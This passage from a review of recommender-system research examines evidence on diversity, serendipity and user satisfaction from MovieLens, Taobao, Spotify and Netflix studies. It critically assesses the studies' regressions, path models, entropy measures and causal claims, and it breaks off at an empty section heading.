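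Both companies treated variety as a way to increase use. In *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes*, Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues (2025) applied DPPs at pass Culture, a French public program that gives young people money to spend on culture. The work was part of an effort to broaden what the program's audience takes part in. Even there, they describe diversifying without hurting core business metrics as a significant challenge.

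Wang and colleagues also tested how strongly to diversify, and found a pattern much like the one on BookCrossing. As they raised the strength, users watched a steadily wider range of topics and more from unfamiliar channels, while the predicted relevance of the page fell. The number of daily users peaked at a middle setting, then declined even as viewing kept getting broader.

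## Serendipity and satisfaction on MovieLens and Taobao

A serendipitous recommendation has to be both unexpected and welcome, whereas a diversified list can please people without surprising them. Researchers had long claimed, with little evidence, that serendipitous recommendations broaden people's preferences and leave them more satisfied. In *Investigating Serendipity in Recommender Systems Based on Real User Feedback*, Kotkov, Konstan and colleagues (2018) found only one study that had measured these benefits, a test of a music recommender with 21 users by Zhang and colleagues (2012). The users rated the recommendations from a serendipity-oriented version lower, but most preferred using it.

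Two much larger surveys followed, one of film viewers and one of shoppers, and they gave different answers about satisfaction.

### What MovieLens users remembered

Kotkov and colleagues emailed 2,305 active MovieLens users, and 475 of them answered every question about at least one film. The researchers asked each user about the five least popular films that he or she had rated 3.5 stars or higher in the previous three months. They chose obscure films because people are more likely to have discovered these through the site than through friends or television. The answers covered 2,146 user-film pairs.

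Two of the statements in the survey concerned novelty and four concerned unexpectedness. Pairing one of each gave eight definitions of serendipity, and a film met a definition if both statements in the pair were true of it. One definition, for example, covers films that a person first heard of through MovieLens and that differed from the person's usual films. The high rating met the requirement that the film be welcome.

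The researchers then tested whether films that met a definition got higher answers on two further statements, about broadened preferences and about being glad to have watched the film. They used a regression for ordered answers, which can be written as

$$\log \frac{P(Y > j)}{P(Y \le j)} = \beta x + u_k - \alpha_j$$

Y is the answer on a scale from 1 to 5, x is 1 if the film meets the definition and 0 otherwise, u adjusts for how readily person k agrees in general, and the α terms are the cutoffs between answers. The coefficient β measures the association between x and Y. A β of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds of a higher answer, and a β of 0 leaves them unchanged. The table gives the coefficients for the six statements taken one at a time, and asterisks mark statistically significant results.

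| What the person said about the film | Broadened preferences | Glad to have watched it |
|---|---|---|
| First heard of it through MovieLens | 0.74* | 0.13 |
| MovieLens influenced the decision to watch it | 0.78* | 0.31 |
| Had not expected to enjoy it | 0.60* | −0.91* |
| Would not normally have discovered it alone | 2.12* | 0.19 |
| It differed from the person's usual films | 1.87* | −0.03 |
| Surprised that MovieLens picked it | 1.09* | −0.45 |

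Seven of the eight full definitions of serendipity were also associated with broadened preferences, with the odds of a higher answer between 2.7 and 5.3 times as high. None was associated with higher satisfaction.

For that second result, the researchers detected no effect, which is weaker than showing that there is none. People had rated the films highly and were glad to have watched most of them, so there was little room for serendipity to increase their satisfaction. Each definition covered only 63 to 181 films, and the threshold for significance was strict (p < 0.0005) because of the number of tests. Six of the eight coefficients for satisfaction were positive. The two negative ones were for the definitions that required a person not to have expected to enjoy the film. That was also the only statement in the table associated with significantly lower satisfaction.

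Serendipity was fairly common, with 14 percent of the films in the survey meeting at least one definition. Adjusting for the ratings below the cutoff, Kotkov and colleagues estimated that up to 8.5 percent of all films that people rate on the site are serendipitous. Their estimate for films that MovieLens had led people to watch was up to 69 percent. This second figure overstates how well the recommender does, because the survey left out every recommended film that people watched and didn't like.

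Serendipitous films also had higher predicted ratings than the others, which surprised the researchers. They suggested that even a recommender built for accuracy may help people find serendipitous films. But MovieLens is more likely to recommend films with high predicted ratings, and every definition of serendipity includes a role for MovieLens, so some of this link may follow from the definitions. The link was also weak. Given one serendipitous film and one other, a model that used predicted rating, popularity and two measures of similarity would pick the serendipitous one about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

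### How much "broadened my preferences" means

The finding about preferences is based on one questionnaire item. People rated how much they agreed that "Watching this movie broadened my preferences", which meant, according to the questionnaire, that they were now interested in "a wider selection of movies".

This is a self-report of a change in taste. Someone who agrees is comparing her present interests with what she remembers of her earlier ones, and attributing the difference to a film she may have watched more than six months ago, as was the case for about 40 percent of the films. The researchers did not check whether people who agreed went on to watch a wider range of films. The item also resembles some of the statements it was tested against. A person who has just said that she liked a film and that it was unlike her usual ones has almost said that it broadened her preferences. The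 two largest coefficients in the table belong to the statements closest in meaning to broadening.

A small experiment gives another reason for caution. In *RecField*, Oku (2026) asked people to build a profile of their taste in films by arranging titles on a canvas, and adapted the MovieLens statements to ask about favorites they had found while doing so. Oku randomly assigned 80 people to a version with or without recommendations, and 57 finished. The recommendations were simple lists of films that shared something, such as a director or a genre, with a group the person had made.

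The group with recommendations agreed more strongly that discovering their favorites had broadened their preferences, but they did not rate the films as more novel or unexpected. Only 14 percent of the favorites they rated came straight from a recommendation list, and the difference in broadening between the groups was about as large for the other favorites. Oku concludes that recommendations can help indirectly, by prompting people to explore for themselves.

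That may be right, and random assignment makes it more credible than the MovieLens correlations. But these people reported broader preferences at the end of a session meant to last about ten minutes, after seeing lists of films much like the ones they had already chosen, so the statement may partly measure enthusiasm.

### One product each on Taobao

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2019) ran the survey for *How Serendipity Improves User Satisfaction with Recommendations?* inside the shopping app Mobile Taobao. The first author is Li Chen of Hong Kong Baptist University, not the Chen of the Google experiments described earlier. Each participant saw one recommended product, with its picture, price and a short description, and immediately answered nine questions about it and ten about their own curiosity. The survey drew 3,039 participants, and the researchers analyzed 2,348 responses after removing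 incomplete, careless, repeated and outlying ones.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four algorithms. The baseline recommended the most-clicked product to everyone in its group. The other three used collaborative filtering based on clicks instead of ratings.

The relevance version found shoppers who had clicked the same products in the same department, such as toys or clothes, at around the same time, and recommended what those shoppers had clicked. The novelty version paired products from different categories that the same people tended to click, so it tended to lead people away from what they usually looked at.

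The serendipity version built on the novelty version by adding the order of the clicks. It scored the link from a product j that the shopper had clicked to a candidate i as

$$\mathrm{sim}_{\mathrm{seq}}(i,j) = \sum_{u:\ j \text{ before } i} w_u \sum_{(m,n)} \mathrm{sim}(m,n)$$

The outer sum covers people who clicked j and later i. The inner sum adds the similarities between neighboring products in the sequence they clicked from j to i. Suppose many people looked at a tent, then a camping stove, then a cast-iron pan. The pan gets a high score for someone who has just looked at a tent, because many others followed that sequence and each product in it is similar to the next. The weight w is larger for people whose clicks differ from those of others who clicked both products, which favors less obvious sequences.

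Chen and colleagues ranked all 2,348 answers to each question from lowest to highest, then averaged the ranks for each algorithm. If the algorithms made no difference, every average in the table would be close to 1,175.

| Answer | Most-clicked product | Relevance version | Novelty version | Serendipity version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 1,048 | 1,169 | 1,130 | 1,346 |
| Timely | 1,003 | 1,111 | 1,182 | 1,396 |
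| Novel | 1,079 | 1,148 | 1,182 | 1,285 |
| Unexpected | 1,301 | 1,178 | 1,102 | 1,122 |
| Pleasant surprise | 1,062 | 1,143 | 1,183 | 1,306 |
| Satisfied | 1,013 | 1,155 | 1,184 | 1,340 |

The serendipity version satisfied people significantly more than each of the others. People found the most-clicked product both the least satisfying and the most unexpected. This fits the MovieLens result for films that people had not expected to enjoy, and it would also make sense if the app showed a best-selling baby stroller to people without children.

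People in the serendipity group were also the most likely to return to the recommended product. More than 17 percent clicked on it again later that day, compared with 6.1 percent for the novelty version, 1 percent for the relevance version and nobody for the most-clicked product. The researchers don't claim that the recommendation caused these clicks. Part of the gap could come from the algorithm picking products people were about to look at anyway.

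### Serendipity as a cause of satisfaction

Chen and colleagues also fitted a path model, a set of linked regressions in which some answers predict others. Its coefficients are standardized, so a coefficient of 0.31 means that a rise of one standard deviation in one answer goes with a rise of 0.31 standard deviations in another, when the other predictors stay the same. The two most important equations were

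$$\text{satisfaction} \approx 0.31\,\text{serendipity} + 0.28\,\text{timeliness} + 0.27\,\text{relevance} + 0.08\,\text{novelty}$$

$$\text{serendipity} \approx 0.37\,\text{timeliness} + 0.26\,\text{relevance} + 0.23\,\text{unexpectedness} + 0.18\,\text{novelty}$$

Each accounts for more than 60 percent of the variation in its outcome. Serendipity is the strongest direct predictor of satisfaction, and novelty matters much less. The researchers call these relationships causal.

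The researchers randomly assigned algorithms, not feelings, so the experiment supports the claim that the serendipity version made people more satisfied than the other three did, but it doesn't support that description. The coefficients come from one questionnaire that each person answered in one sitting, and the researchers chose the direction of the arrows. A shopper may call a product a pleasant surprise because she is satisfied with it. The model fits the data very well, but a model with some of the arrows reversed could fit just as well. As with the readers on BookCrossing, people in a generous mood may also have given high marks to everything.

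The experiment can't establish the causal claim either, because the algorithms differed in too many ways at once. People found the products from the serendipity version more relevant than those from the relevance version, more novel than those from the novelty version, and much more timely than either, but not more unexpected. The serendipity version may have won simply because it was the best recommender of the four. Isolating the effect of surprise would require algorithms that differ only in how unexpected their picks are, much as Willemsen and colleagues varied diversity while holding predicted quality steady.

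Even if we accept the model's causal paths, unexpectedness has little effect on satisfaction. It acts only through serendipity, so its total effect is 0.23 × 0.31, or about 0.07. Summed over all paths, the total effects are about 0.40 for timeliness, 0.35 for relevance and 0.15 for novelty, so a designer who accepted the model would work on timeliness first.

### Curiosity

The ten questions about curiosity came from a standard psychological scale that measures how much a person seeks out new experiences and welcomes uncertainty. Chen and colleagues split the participants at the median score. The serendipity version satisfied the more curious half significantly more than the relevance and novelty versions did, but neither difference was significant for the less curious half.

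The less curious half also leaned toward the serendipity version, by about two thirds as much. Their preference wasn't significant, but a significant result in one group and a nonsignificant one in another don't establish that the groups differ. The researchers tested the difference directly in the path model. The link between serendipity and satisfaction grew stronger with curiosity, but the coefficient for this change was 0.04, small compared with 0.31 for the link itself. The link between novelty and serendipity also strengthened with curiosity, by a similar amount.

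Curiosity therefore seems to matter somewhat. Chen and colleagues suggest that a recommender could adjust serendipity to each person's curiosity instead of maximizing it for everyone. YouTube's system already did something similar with unfamiliar channels.

### Why the two surveys differ

The most important difference is probably what each survey compared. On MovieLens, people had liked every film in the comparison, so the survey tested whether serendipitous favorites satisfied them more than ordinary ones. On Taobao, many of the products were ones that people didn't want. The products that scored low on serendipity there included all the bad suggestions, which naturally also scored low on satisfaction.

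Differences in the surveys' wording widen the gap. The MovieLens researchers built their measure of serendipity from statements about discovery, expectation and surprise. One was about whether the person had expected to enjoy the film, but none was about whether the surprise was pleasant. The Taobao researchers asked directly whether the product was "a pleasant surprise", using a common Chinese word, *jingxi*. Chen and colleagues translate its two characters as "surprising" and "relevant", but the second ordinarily means "joy". People who agree are already saying they are pleased, so a strong link with satisfaction is partly built into the question.

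The surveys were also taken at different points. Taobao shoppers reacted to the picture and price of an item the system had just offered them. MovieLens users looked back on a film they had chosen and watched, and by then its quality may have mattered more than the surprise of finding it.

The type of product could matter as well. Timeliness was the best predictor of serendipity on Taobao, where a good camera is a poor suggestion for someone who bought one last week. Film recommendations have no close equivalent to this problem. Chen and colleagues suggest that the type of product and the wording of survey questions could also explain conflicting findings about novelty. Ekstrand and colleagues (2014) had found that novelty lowered satisfaction with film recommendations, but they measured novelty by asking which list had more films that people would not have thought to consider.

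Given these differences, the surveys conflict less than their main findings suggest. Both are consistent with the view that people like welcome surprises because they are welcome, and that surprise itself adds little satisfaction. Neither survey was designed to test that view.

### Formulas against feelings

Most researchers calculate serendipity from records of past behavior, using formulas like those in the first section, and never ask users. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *User Validation of Recommendation Serendipity Metrics*, checked such formulas against what shoppers said. They kept the Taobao survey open until March 2018 and got usable answers from 11,429 people. This sample is larger than the first survey's but not independent of it, since both surveys began on the same day and used the same four algorithms.

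They tested 22 formulas for the surprise part of serendipity. Some measured how far a product was from what the person had clicked in the past three months, and others measured how unpopular it was. Most of the formulas correlated very weakly with how unexpected people found the product. The best formula counted the steps between the product and the person's earlier clicks in Taobao's category tree. Its correlation was 0.13, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The formulas based on popularity did no better than 0.05.

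For serendipity, the correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.04, so no formula for surprise could identify the products that people called a pleasant surprise. Self-information, the popularity-based measure of novelty, had a correlation of −0.03 with whether people found the product novel. The researchers acknowledge that three months of clicks from some of Taobao's users may be a poor guide to popularity, but this is still a bad result for a measure that many papers report as if it were novelty.

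Multiplying the better surprise scores by shoppers' own relevance scores raised the correlation with serendipity to between 0.50 and 0.62, far higher than the surprise scores achieved alone. Multiplying by the shoppers' timeliness scores as well raised it to about 0.7. Because shoppers gave these scores in the same questionnaire that measured serendipity, the increase mostly shows that people who call a product relevant and timely also tend to call it a pleasant surprise. A recommender working from old records does not have these answers. The researchers did not report how well relevance and timeliness correlated with serendipity without the surprise formula, so it is unclear whether the formula contributed anything.

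Even with this help, one of the combined formulas had a correlation of only 0.02 with felt serendipity. It counted a product only if the person found it relevant and its category was absent from their history. This is nearly the serendipity formula that Google's researchers used. It may have done badly because the average participant had clicked about 1,500 products in three months, which left few categories untouched. The result may not carry over to video, but anyone who turns such a formula into a reward should first check it against what users report.

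The formulas were more useful for comparing algorithms. People found some of the four algorithms' products more unexpected than others, and several of the surprise formulas reproduced these differences. Several combined formulas did the same for serendipity. A formula's errors can outweigh the signal for one person but partly cancel out over thousands, so it may identify the more surprising of two systems even though it tells us almost nothing about any single recommendation. The serendipity comparisons, however, still relied on the shoppers' own answers about relevance.

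### What people mean by a serendipitous find

Formulas for serendipity may match people's feelings so poorly partly because the word covers several different experiences. Binst, Michiels and Smets (2025), in *What Is Serendipity?*, interviewed 17 people in Belgium about valuable discoveries they had made through recommendations on services such as Spotify, Netflix and Instagram. They used grounded theory, building categories from the interviews and testing them in further interviews until nothing new turned up, and the last three interviews left the categories unchanged.

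They concluded that people experience a find as serendipitous when it is fortuitous, refreshing and enriching. Each quality can arise in several ways. For example, a find can be refreshing because it is new to the person, differs from their usual choices, or revives an old interest. One participant had forgotten about Taylor Swift until a TikTok trend used one of her songs, and ended up collecting her records and traveling to a concert.

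The most useful distinction is between finds that broaden a person's taste and finds that deepen it. On the fashion site Zalando, one man bought a pair of moccasin-style shoes that he said he would never have bought on his own, and he came to love the style, which is an example of taste-broadening. Another man discovered a new wave band from Belarus and used Spotify's song radio to find more like it. He and his friends now go to new wave parties and attend a festival in The Hague every year. Binst and colleagues call this taste-deepening because the genre already suited his taste.

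A metric based on unfamiliar categories would count the shoes but might miss the band, even though the band seems to have changed its listener's life more. It might also miss Taylor Swift, because the person who rediscovered her had listened to her before. A system rewarded only for crossing into new categories would have no incentive to recommend either artist.

Seventeen interviews can't establish how common such experiences are. Ten of the participants were between 20 and 30, and the interviewer asked specifically for good discoveries. Many participants struggled to think of a recommendation that had improved their lives. Some described the opposite. One man liked a few posts during a sad period, and within a day or two his Instagram page was full of depressing videos.

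If a find must be enriching to count as serendipitous, then serendipity is good for people by definition. A satisfaction survey can therefore test only whether the other ingredients, such as chance and unfamiliarity, add anything to an item that people already find worthwhile.

### A questionnaire for serendipity

In October 2026, two of the same researchers published *The Serendiptionnaire* (Binst and Smets, 2026), which presents a questionnaire based on these interviews. They argue that a single question about pleasant surprises merges experiences that researchers ought to separate. On their view, the weak correlations on Taobao could mean that the formulas are bad or that the question was too vague. Both may be true, but vagueness does little to explain why some formulas failed to predict whether people found a product novel, because that question is fairly plain.

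The questionnaire has a short set of statements for each way in which a find can be fortuitous, refreshing or enriching. Researchers choose the sets that match the kind of serendipity they want to study. A set counts as satisfied if the person at least somewhat agrees with any one of its positive statements, and every chosen set must be satisfied. For taste-broadening serendipity the rule is

$$\text{taste-broadening} = \text{fortuitous} \land \text{unusual} \land \text{intriguing}$$

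where ∧ means "and". The result is a yes or a no. Binst and Smets warn that all the answers must refer to the same thing. Otherwise, a person who saw one odd video and a different, fascinating one could pass the test without having had any serendipitous find at all.

The researchers describe the questionnaire as validated, in a narrow sense. They held 27 interviews in three rounds of nine between May 2025 and May 2026. Each person browsed a familiar platform, then filled in the questionnaire while thinking aloud, and the researchers reworded whatever people misread. By the last round, most people understood most of the statements as intended, but some still misunderstood the statements about finding something unintentionally. People who had opened an app for entertainment and found it often felt that everything had gone as planned, even though they had not been looking for the particular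 video they enjoyed.

This shows that people can understand the questions, but not that their answers are stable from one day to the next, that the answers distinguish one recommender from another, or that people who score high on taste-broadening go on to choose different things. Binst and Smets reported no statistical tests of this kind. They argue that the usual check that the statements in a set agree with one another doesn't apply, because any one of them is enough. That is reasonable, but it makes the other checks more important.

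The interviews did improve the theory. In 2025 the researchers had said that a serendipitous find must be unintentional and have no negative side. They dropped both rules because people who open an app to discover music can still happen on something that changes their taste, and upsetting news can be useful. They also removed statements about content that "broadened my horizon", because these imply that the content was good for the person. The MovieLens item on broadened preferences has much the same problem.

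The statements on empowerment needed the most rewriting. Many participants did not understand the word "empowering" and found statements about feeling capable too vague. Only two statements, both about self-esteem, were kept. Binst and Smets came closer to the idea of having more options in their account of inspiration, which includes a person's impression of having more ways to act than before. But the final statements on inspiration cover creativity, imagination, new ideas and being inspired, not what people could now do that they couldn't do before.

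## Individual and collective diversity on Spotify and Netflix

Most companies reward their recommenders for how much people use the service, so any attempt to broaden what people consume has to be compared with what happens under that reward. A 2019 Spotify experiment gives some of the best evidence of its effects, because the company randomly assigned the recommendations and wanted only to increase listening.

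### Podcasts for people who had never played one

For two weeks one spring, Spotify put a shelf called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of its app's home screen. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, analyzed the results for 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on Spotify. One group saw the ten podcasts most popular among people of their gender, age group and country. For the other group, a neural network picked ten podcasts for each person, based mainly on the music they listened to.

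Holtz and colleagues measured individual diversity as the entropy of each person's listening over Spotify's 13 podcast categories. If a podcast had several category tags, they split each stream evenly among them. For collective diversity, they used

$$ID = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left[ 1 - \cos(\Gamma_j, \bar{\Gamma}) \right]^2$$

where Γ with subscript j lists the share of person j's listening that went to each category, and Γ with a bar is the average of these lists over all n listeners. The cosine is 1 when a person's mix matches the average and falls toward 0 as they diverge. The measure is therefore high when listeners differ from one another.

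The table gives the change with personalized recommendations, compared with popular ones.

| | Whole app | Home screen | Rest of the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast streams per user | +28.90% | +55.75% | +10.47% |
| Individual diversity, among people who streamed a podcast | −11.51% | −17.70% | −3.31% |
| Collective diversity, among the same people | +5.96% | +14.04% | no significant change |

Personalization got people to listen more. Each listener had narrower tastes, but listeners differed more from one another. Holtz and colleagues call this an engagement-diversity tradeoff.

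They do not treat the 11.51 percent as a causal effect, because it compares only people who streamed at least one podcast. Personalization increased the number of such people by 36 percent, so the listeners in the two groups were no longer comparable. Someone who tries podcasts only when the app finds one that suits her exactly may have had narrower interests all along. If we count everyone in the experiment and give people who streamed nothing an entropy of zero, individual diversity rose by 21.16 percent. The two results are compatible because 1.36 times as many listeners, averaging about 0.885 times the entropy, give a total about 1.2 times as large.

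The researchers also estimated the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast whichever list they saw. For this group, entropy fell by 0.070, or about 0.1 bits. The researchers could not observe who was in the group, so they estimated each person's probability of being in it from age, gender and account age. They call the estimated effect causal, which requires assuming that, among people alike in these respects, those who would have listened anyway and those who listened only because of personalization would have equally varied listening. That is hard to believe, since the two groups differ in how readily they try podcasts.

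Entropy is also a poor measure of taste when people listen to very little. People who listened only because of personalization streamed an average of about 1.5 podcasts during the experiment. Someone who streams a single podcast with two tags has an entropy of 1 bit, more than the average listener in either group. If the popular podcasts carried more tags than the personalized ones, entropy would fall even if nobody's interests had narrowed. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the drop comes from this.

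The same problem affects the measure of collective diversity, since a person with one tag is usually further from the average mix than a person with two. But another result supports the rise in collective diversity without relying on tags. Among the top 1,000 podcasts, the Gini coefficient for streams fell from 0.692 to 0.642, so listening was spread more evenly across shows. The evidence that personalization made the audience as a whole more varied is therefore better than the evidence that it narrowed what individuals listened to.

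### The rest of the app and the following months

The shelf appeared only on the home screen, but people with personalized recommendations also streamed more podcasts from search and their own libraries, and the range of those podcasts was slightly narrower. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may change what people look for on their own.

A simpler explanation for much of this could be that people returned to shows they had found on the shelf, which is a smaller change than acquiring a new taste. Spotify hid the shelf as soon as a person had streamed or followed any podcast. Someone who found a true crime show there had to reach the next episode another way, and if she searched for it, her stream counted as listening from the rest of the app.

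The researchers followed both groups until mid-July and found that the differences in streams, individual diversity and collective diversity shrank quickly or disappeared after the experiment. They conclude that a short exposure to personalized recommendations doesn't change long-term listening. The comparison is complicated because Spotify removed the shelf after the experiment and then, in late May, gave everyone the personalized version in a less prominent place. But neither group had the shelf in the weeks between, so a strong new habit should have been visible then.

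Two weeks is too short to test what years of personalization do. Spotify also calculated all the recommendations before the experiment began and didn't update them, so the experiment couldn't test the feedback loop between listening and recommending.

### How individual and collective diversity move apart

Holtz and colleagues use a small example to show how individual and collective diversity can move in opposite directions. Four people use a service with four items, A, B, C and D, and at first each person consumes a different one. A recommender then leads all four to consume both A and B. Each person's consumption becomes more varied, with its entropy rising from 0 to 1 bit. But the group now consumes two items instead of four, and everyone consumes the same ones, so collective diversity as measured by the formula falls from 0.25 to 0.

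*Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) had predicted this pattern from a model. Recommenders can lead each person to new products while leading many people to the same ones. Spotify's result was the opposite.

The best experimental evidence for the pattern in the example is Lee and Hosanagar (2017), *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*. In August 2013, a large retailer randomly divided visitors to its Canadian website into three groups. Most saw no recommendations. About a tenth saw products that other viewers of the same item had also viewed, and another tenth saw products that its buyers had also bought. The data covered 1,138,238 visitors and 82,290 products over two weeks.

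Both kinds of recommendation concentrated sales on fewer types of product, and the effect was stronger for recommendations based on purchases. Individual shoppers' purchases did not clearly become less varied, but this result is weak because most buyers bought only one product during the experiment, which left almost no variety to measure.

Lee and Hosanagar looked for an explanation by examining which types of product the same people bought. Among shoppers shown recommendations based on purchases, the five best-selling types each shared buyers with an average of 52 other types, compared with 36 among shoppers without recommendations. So people were combining more types of product, but their combinations were similar to one another's, and the best-selling type's share of sales rose from 2.2 to 5.6 percent. Niche products sold more with recommendations, but popular products gained more, so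 niche products lost market share.

Holtz and colleagues suggest that differences in algorithms, settings and measures may explain why personalization made collective consumption more varied on Spotify but less varied at the retailer. They note that earlier studies mostly counted sales of products instead of categories. The choice of measure can't be the whole explanation, because consumption on Spotify was also more varied when measured by the Gini coefficient for individual podcasts.

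The comparison groups probably matter more. The retailer's comparison group had no recommendations and found products through search and browsing. In Spotify's comparison group, everyone of the same gender, age group and country saw the same list of hits, which tends to lead many people to play the same shows. Personalization could easily make consumption more concentrated than it would be with no recommendations, but less concentrated than it would be with a list of hits. Neither experiment included both comparisons, so this explanation remains untested.

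### Netflix with other recommenders

Netflix has estimated what would happen under several alternatives, though with a model instead of an experiment. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, fitted the model to 35 days of viewing in early 2025 by about 2 million American users, who had some 7,000 titles to choose from. In simplified form, the appeal of title j to viewer i on day t is

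$$u_{ijt} = A_{it} \cdot B_j + \beta_j r_{ijt} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

A describes the viewer's current tastes, which the model infers from what they have watched, and B describes the title. The variable r is 1 if Netflix recommends the title to the viewer that day and 0 otherwise, β is the boost from a recommendation, and ε is random. The full model has separate boosts for different parts of the page. Once the researchers know the boosts, they can replace Netflix's recommendations with others and calculate what people would watch.

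They measured concentration over the whole audience with the Gini coefficient and the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared viewing shares of all titles. The inverse of this index can be read as an effective number of titles. It would be 10 if ten titles split all viewing equally.

| Replacement for Netflix's current recommender | Engagement | Gini coefficient | Herfindahl–Hirschman index | Effective number of titles |
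|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −0.7% | −2.5% | +3% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | −0.1% | +42.5% | −30% |
| Basic matrix factorization | −4% | +1.1% | +37.5% | −27% |

The current recommender beats the list of popular titles on engagement and also spreads viewing over more titles. This agrees with the collective result on Spotify, which also used popular items for comparison. The matrix factorization row shows that personalization alone does not guarantee variety, since this method is personalized but concentrates viewing almost as much as the list of popular titles.

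The Gini coefficient hardly reflects any of this because it compares every title with every other, including thousands that few people watch. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index depends mostly on the biggest hits.

In the model, random recommendations would make viewing only slightly more varied than it is now, because people would still converge on much the same titles. They may really prefer those titles. But the model estimates their tastes from viewing that Netflix's recommendations have already shaped, and simulating random recommendations doesn't remove that influence.

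Netflix checked the model against a real experiment that changed how prominently certain kinds of title appeared for eight groups of about a million users each. The model's predictions of which titles viewers would switch to correlated at 0.86 with what happened. This is good evidence that the model can predict the effects of modest changes to the page. Replacing the whole recommender is a much larger change, and the researchers say viewers would probably come to trust a worse recommender less, which the model doesn't account for. They also didn't tune the matrix factorization method, so the comparison may overstate the current system's advantage. All six authors worked for Netflix as employees or as a paid contractor.

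The researchers also estimated that moderately popular titles gain the most from reaching the right viewers. Almost everyone already wants the biggest hits, and the smallest titles may be too obscure to match reliably with anyone. This differs from the retailer, where popular products gained the most.

None of these estimates measures individual diversity. If Netflix showed each viewer a different narrow range of titles, the effective number of titles could still be very high.

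### Narrowing over the years

To learn how individuals change, researchers need to follow the same people for longer. Nguyen, Hui and colleagues (2014) did this with MovieLens users in *Exploring the filter bubble*, measuring how alike films were by the tags users gave them. They examined separately whether the films MovieLens recommended became more alike over time and whether the films people watched did.

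The films MovieLens recommended became slightly more alike. But the range of films people watched narrowed less for those who followed the recommendations than for those who didn't, and those who followed them also gave their films higher ratings. A post about the study on the website of GroupLens, the research group that runs MovieLens, is titled *Taking Recommendations Improves Consumption Diversity*.

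That title claims too much, because users chose whether to follow recommendations, and those who did may already have been more open to unfamiliar films. The study does show that a system's recommendations can narrow slightly while the people who use it most show less narrowing than others, so measuring only the recommendations could have been misleading.

It also raises the possibility that people narrow what they consume even without recommendations. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Goncalves and Sikdar, 2020) models this with simulated users, who consumed increasingly similar items over time even with no recommender. Recommendations reduced this narrowing but made users more like one another, as in the example with four people.

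Simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues gave partly similar results, in that individual diversity fell even when simulated users ignored recommendations. Relying more on recommendations changed how varied a user's consumption was at the start but had little effect on the downward trend. Aridor and colleagues, by contrast, found that recommendations slowed the narrowing. Both models depend on assumptions about how people choose, so neither can establish what real users would do.

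Barlacchi and colleagues' results for collective diversity depended heavily on the algorithm. On the Amazon data, three of the eight recommenders more than doubled the average overlap between users' purchases when users went from ignoring recommendations to always following them. One of these three, SpectralCF, recommended less than 2 percent of the products in a test before the simulation began. The most accurate recommender in that test also had the widest coverage, at 71 percent.

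### Whether variety keeps subscribers

Companies would have a strong reason to broaden consumption if variety made customers more likely to stay. The usual evidence that it does comes from *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020), which studied the listening of more than 100 million people.

They began by giving every song a position in a 40-dimensional space, based on 850 million playlists, so that songs which often appear on the same playlists are close together. They then scored each listener as

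$$GS(u) = \frac{\sum_j w_j \cos(s_j, \mu_u)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where s is the position of song j, w is the number of times the person played it, and μ is the average position of everything the person played. The score is near 1 for a specialist, whose songs are all close to that average, and lower for a generalist, whose songs are scattered. Unlike entropy, it takes account of how different the songs are from one another.

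Generalists were much more likely to stay. Among the most active subscribers, the share who had left a year later was 3 percentage points above the overall subscriber average for specialists and 7 points below it for generalists. Among the least active, the share who had left was 30 points above average for specialists and 5 points above for generalists. The gap was even larger for people who started with the free version. Among the most active of them, extreme generalists switched to a paid subscription at a rate 38 points above average, compared with 3 points above for extreme specialists.

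These differences are very large, but they don't show that Spotify could keep people by making their listening more varied. Anderson and colleagues compared people who played similar numbers of songs, but those people can still differ in how much they care about music. Suppose 10 percent of music lovers and 30 percent of casual listeners leave each year, and music lovers play more kinds of music. Generalists will then leave less often than specialists. But if Spotify added jazz to the casual listeners' playlists, 30 percent of them would still leave, or perhaps more if they disliked jazz. Anderson and colleagues similarly suggest that varied listening and staying could both be signs of an engaged music lover.

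Another possibility is that some of the generalists are families sharing an account. Their combined listening would look very varied, and they might be slow to cancel because several people would have to agree.

The study's data also suggest that variety is partly a lasting trait. Adjusted for activity, the correlation between people's scores in consecutive months was 0.72, and between scores a year apart it was still 0.56. This makes it more likely that the generalists who stayed were different from the specialists to begin with, though it doesn't rule out change.

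Holtz and colleagues say that narrower listening could lead people to cancel their Spotify subscriptions if this correlation is causal. Zielnicki and colleagues cite Anderson and colleagues when they describe variety as important for long-run satisfaction, and count variety in favor of Netflix's recommender. This seems to be a mistake even if the relationship is causal, because Anderson and colleagues studied how varied each person's listening was, while the Netflix estimates describe how viewing is spread over titles across the whole audience.

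Anderson and colleagues also found that the music people chose for themselves was almost always more varied than the music they heard on Spotify's playlists and radio stations. People whose listening became more varied over a year tended to rely less on those playlists and stations. Again, it is unclear which caused which. People may use recommendations when they want more of the same and search for themselves when they want a change.

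Their category of music chosen for the user also included both personalized playlists and playlists made by editors. *Follow the guides* (2021), a study of music streaming in France, found that recommendations from algorithms and from editors could affect variety in opposite directions, depending on the type of user. It also found that popular French radio stations were generally more repetitive than people's own listening, but often played more songs by less popular artists.

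Anderson and colleagues ran one randomized experiment, with 540,000 users of Spotify's free version and seven playlists, each devoted to a decade of music. Some people heard the most popular songs from the decade, and others heard the songs closest to their usual taste. Choosing songs close to a person's taste increased streams by 26 percent for specialists and 10 percent for generalists, so a system rewarded for streams would give both groups more of what they already liked. The experiment lasted a week and did not test whether more varied listening keeps people subscribed.

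## Tools and defaults that encourage exploration

In most of the experiments described so far, a company or research team decided how varied the recommendations would be for people who had not asked for a change. Other researchers have recruited people who agreed to explore, or given people tools for exploring, and followed them for weeks. These studies help answer whether exploring changes what people like or do afterward, and whether it matters who decides how far they go from their usual taste.

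### Choosing a genre and a distance

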